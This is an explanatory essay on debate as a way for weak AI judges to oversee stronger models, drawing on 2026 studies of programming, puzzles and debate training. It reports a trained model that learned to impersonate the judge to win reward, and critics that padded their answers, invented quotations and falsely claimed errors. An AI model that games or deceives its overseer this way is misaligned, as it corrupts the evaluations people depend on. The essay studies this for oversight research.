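An adviser that argues for the answer it believes resembles a real product more than one assigned a side. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this kind of adviser in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic running on the same model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct.

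The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Debate improved it for three of the five pairs:

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
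| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero, and the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last pair had a wider gap in problem-solving ability than the first but showed no clear gain, so a wide gap wasn't enough for debate to help. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Similarly, a peer helps only if it is right on questions that the receiver gets wrong.

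For debate to help, the judge also had to check the critic's claims for itself. In reviewed samples of correct verdicts, GPT-OSS-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. It seems to have relied on the critic's claims and summarised them. The judges in the three successful pairs nearly always checked, and debate made them 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution.

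Five pairs are too few to separate these two conditions from each other or from general ability. The researchers also didn't instruct any critic to mislead. The successful judges finished within 3 points of their critic's own score, so they depended heavily on a critic that was trying to be right.

One opening criticism produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt. A developer could therefore get most of the protection from a single independent check, which takes much less compute than a debate. Weak judges might also do better with a less hostile exchange. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of each trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did 2.8% to 3.7% worse.

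### Training the debaters

Irving and colleagues expected debaters to become honest through training, but the debaters in these experiments were mostly ordinary models following a prompt. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original proposal in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

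In the control, a model again called Alice wrote solutions and earned a reward whenever the judge accepted them. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised each solution. The judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, Alice earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or Bob by the time training was 30% complete. The judge accepted more and more wrong answers, and Alice's accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse. This stability matters most when nobody knows the correct answers, because developers then can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

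Debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, slightly above the control's 72.6%. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the control and that model.

Bob's behaviour supports Irving's hopes less well. In early trials without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, which impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because Bob earned more by quibbling. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

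The judge was easier to exploit when the researchers weakened it by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. Further argument therefore helped in training, although it added nothing in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

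The researchers also told the debaters to mislead. Alice gave wrong answers at first but stopped during training because correct solutions earned more reward. With the weakened judge, Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing them. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with a Bob who hadn't been told to mislead. But a product that relied on that judge's verdicts would have rejected correct work.
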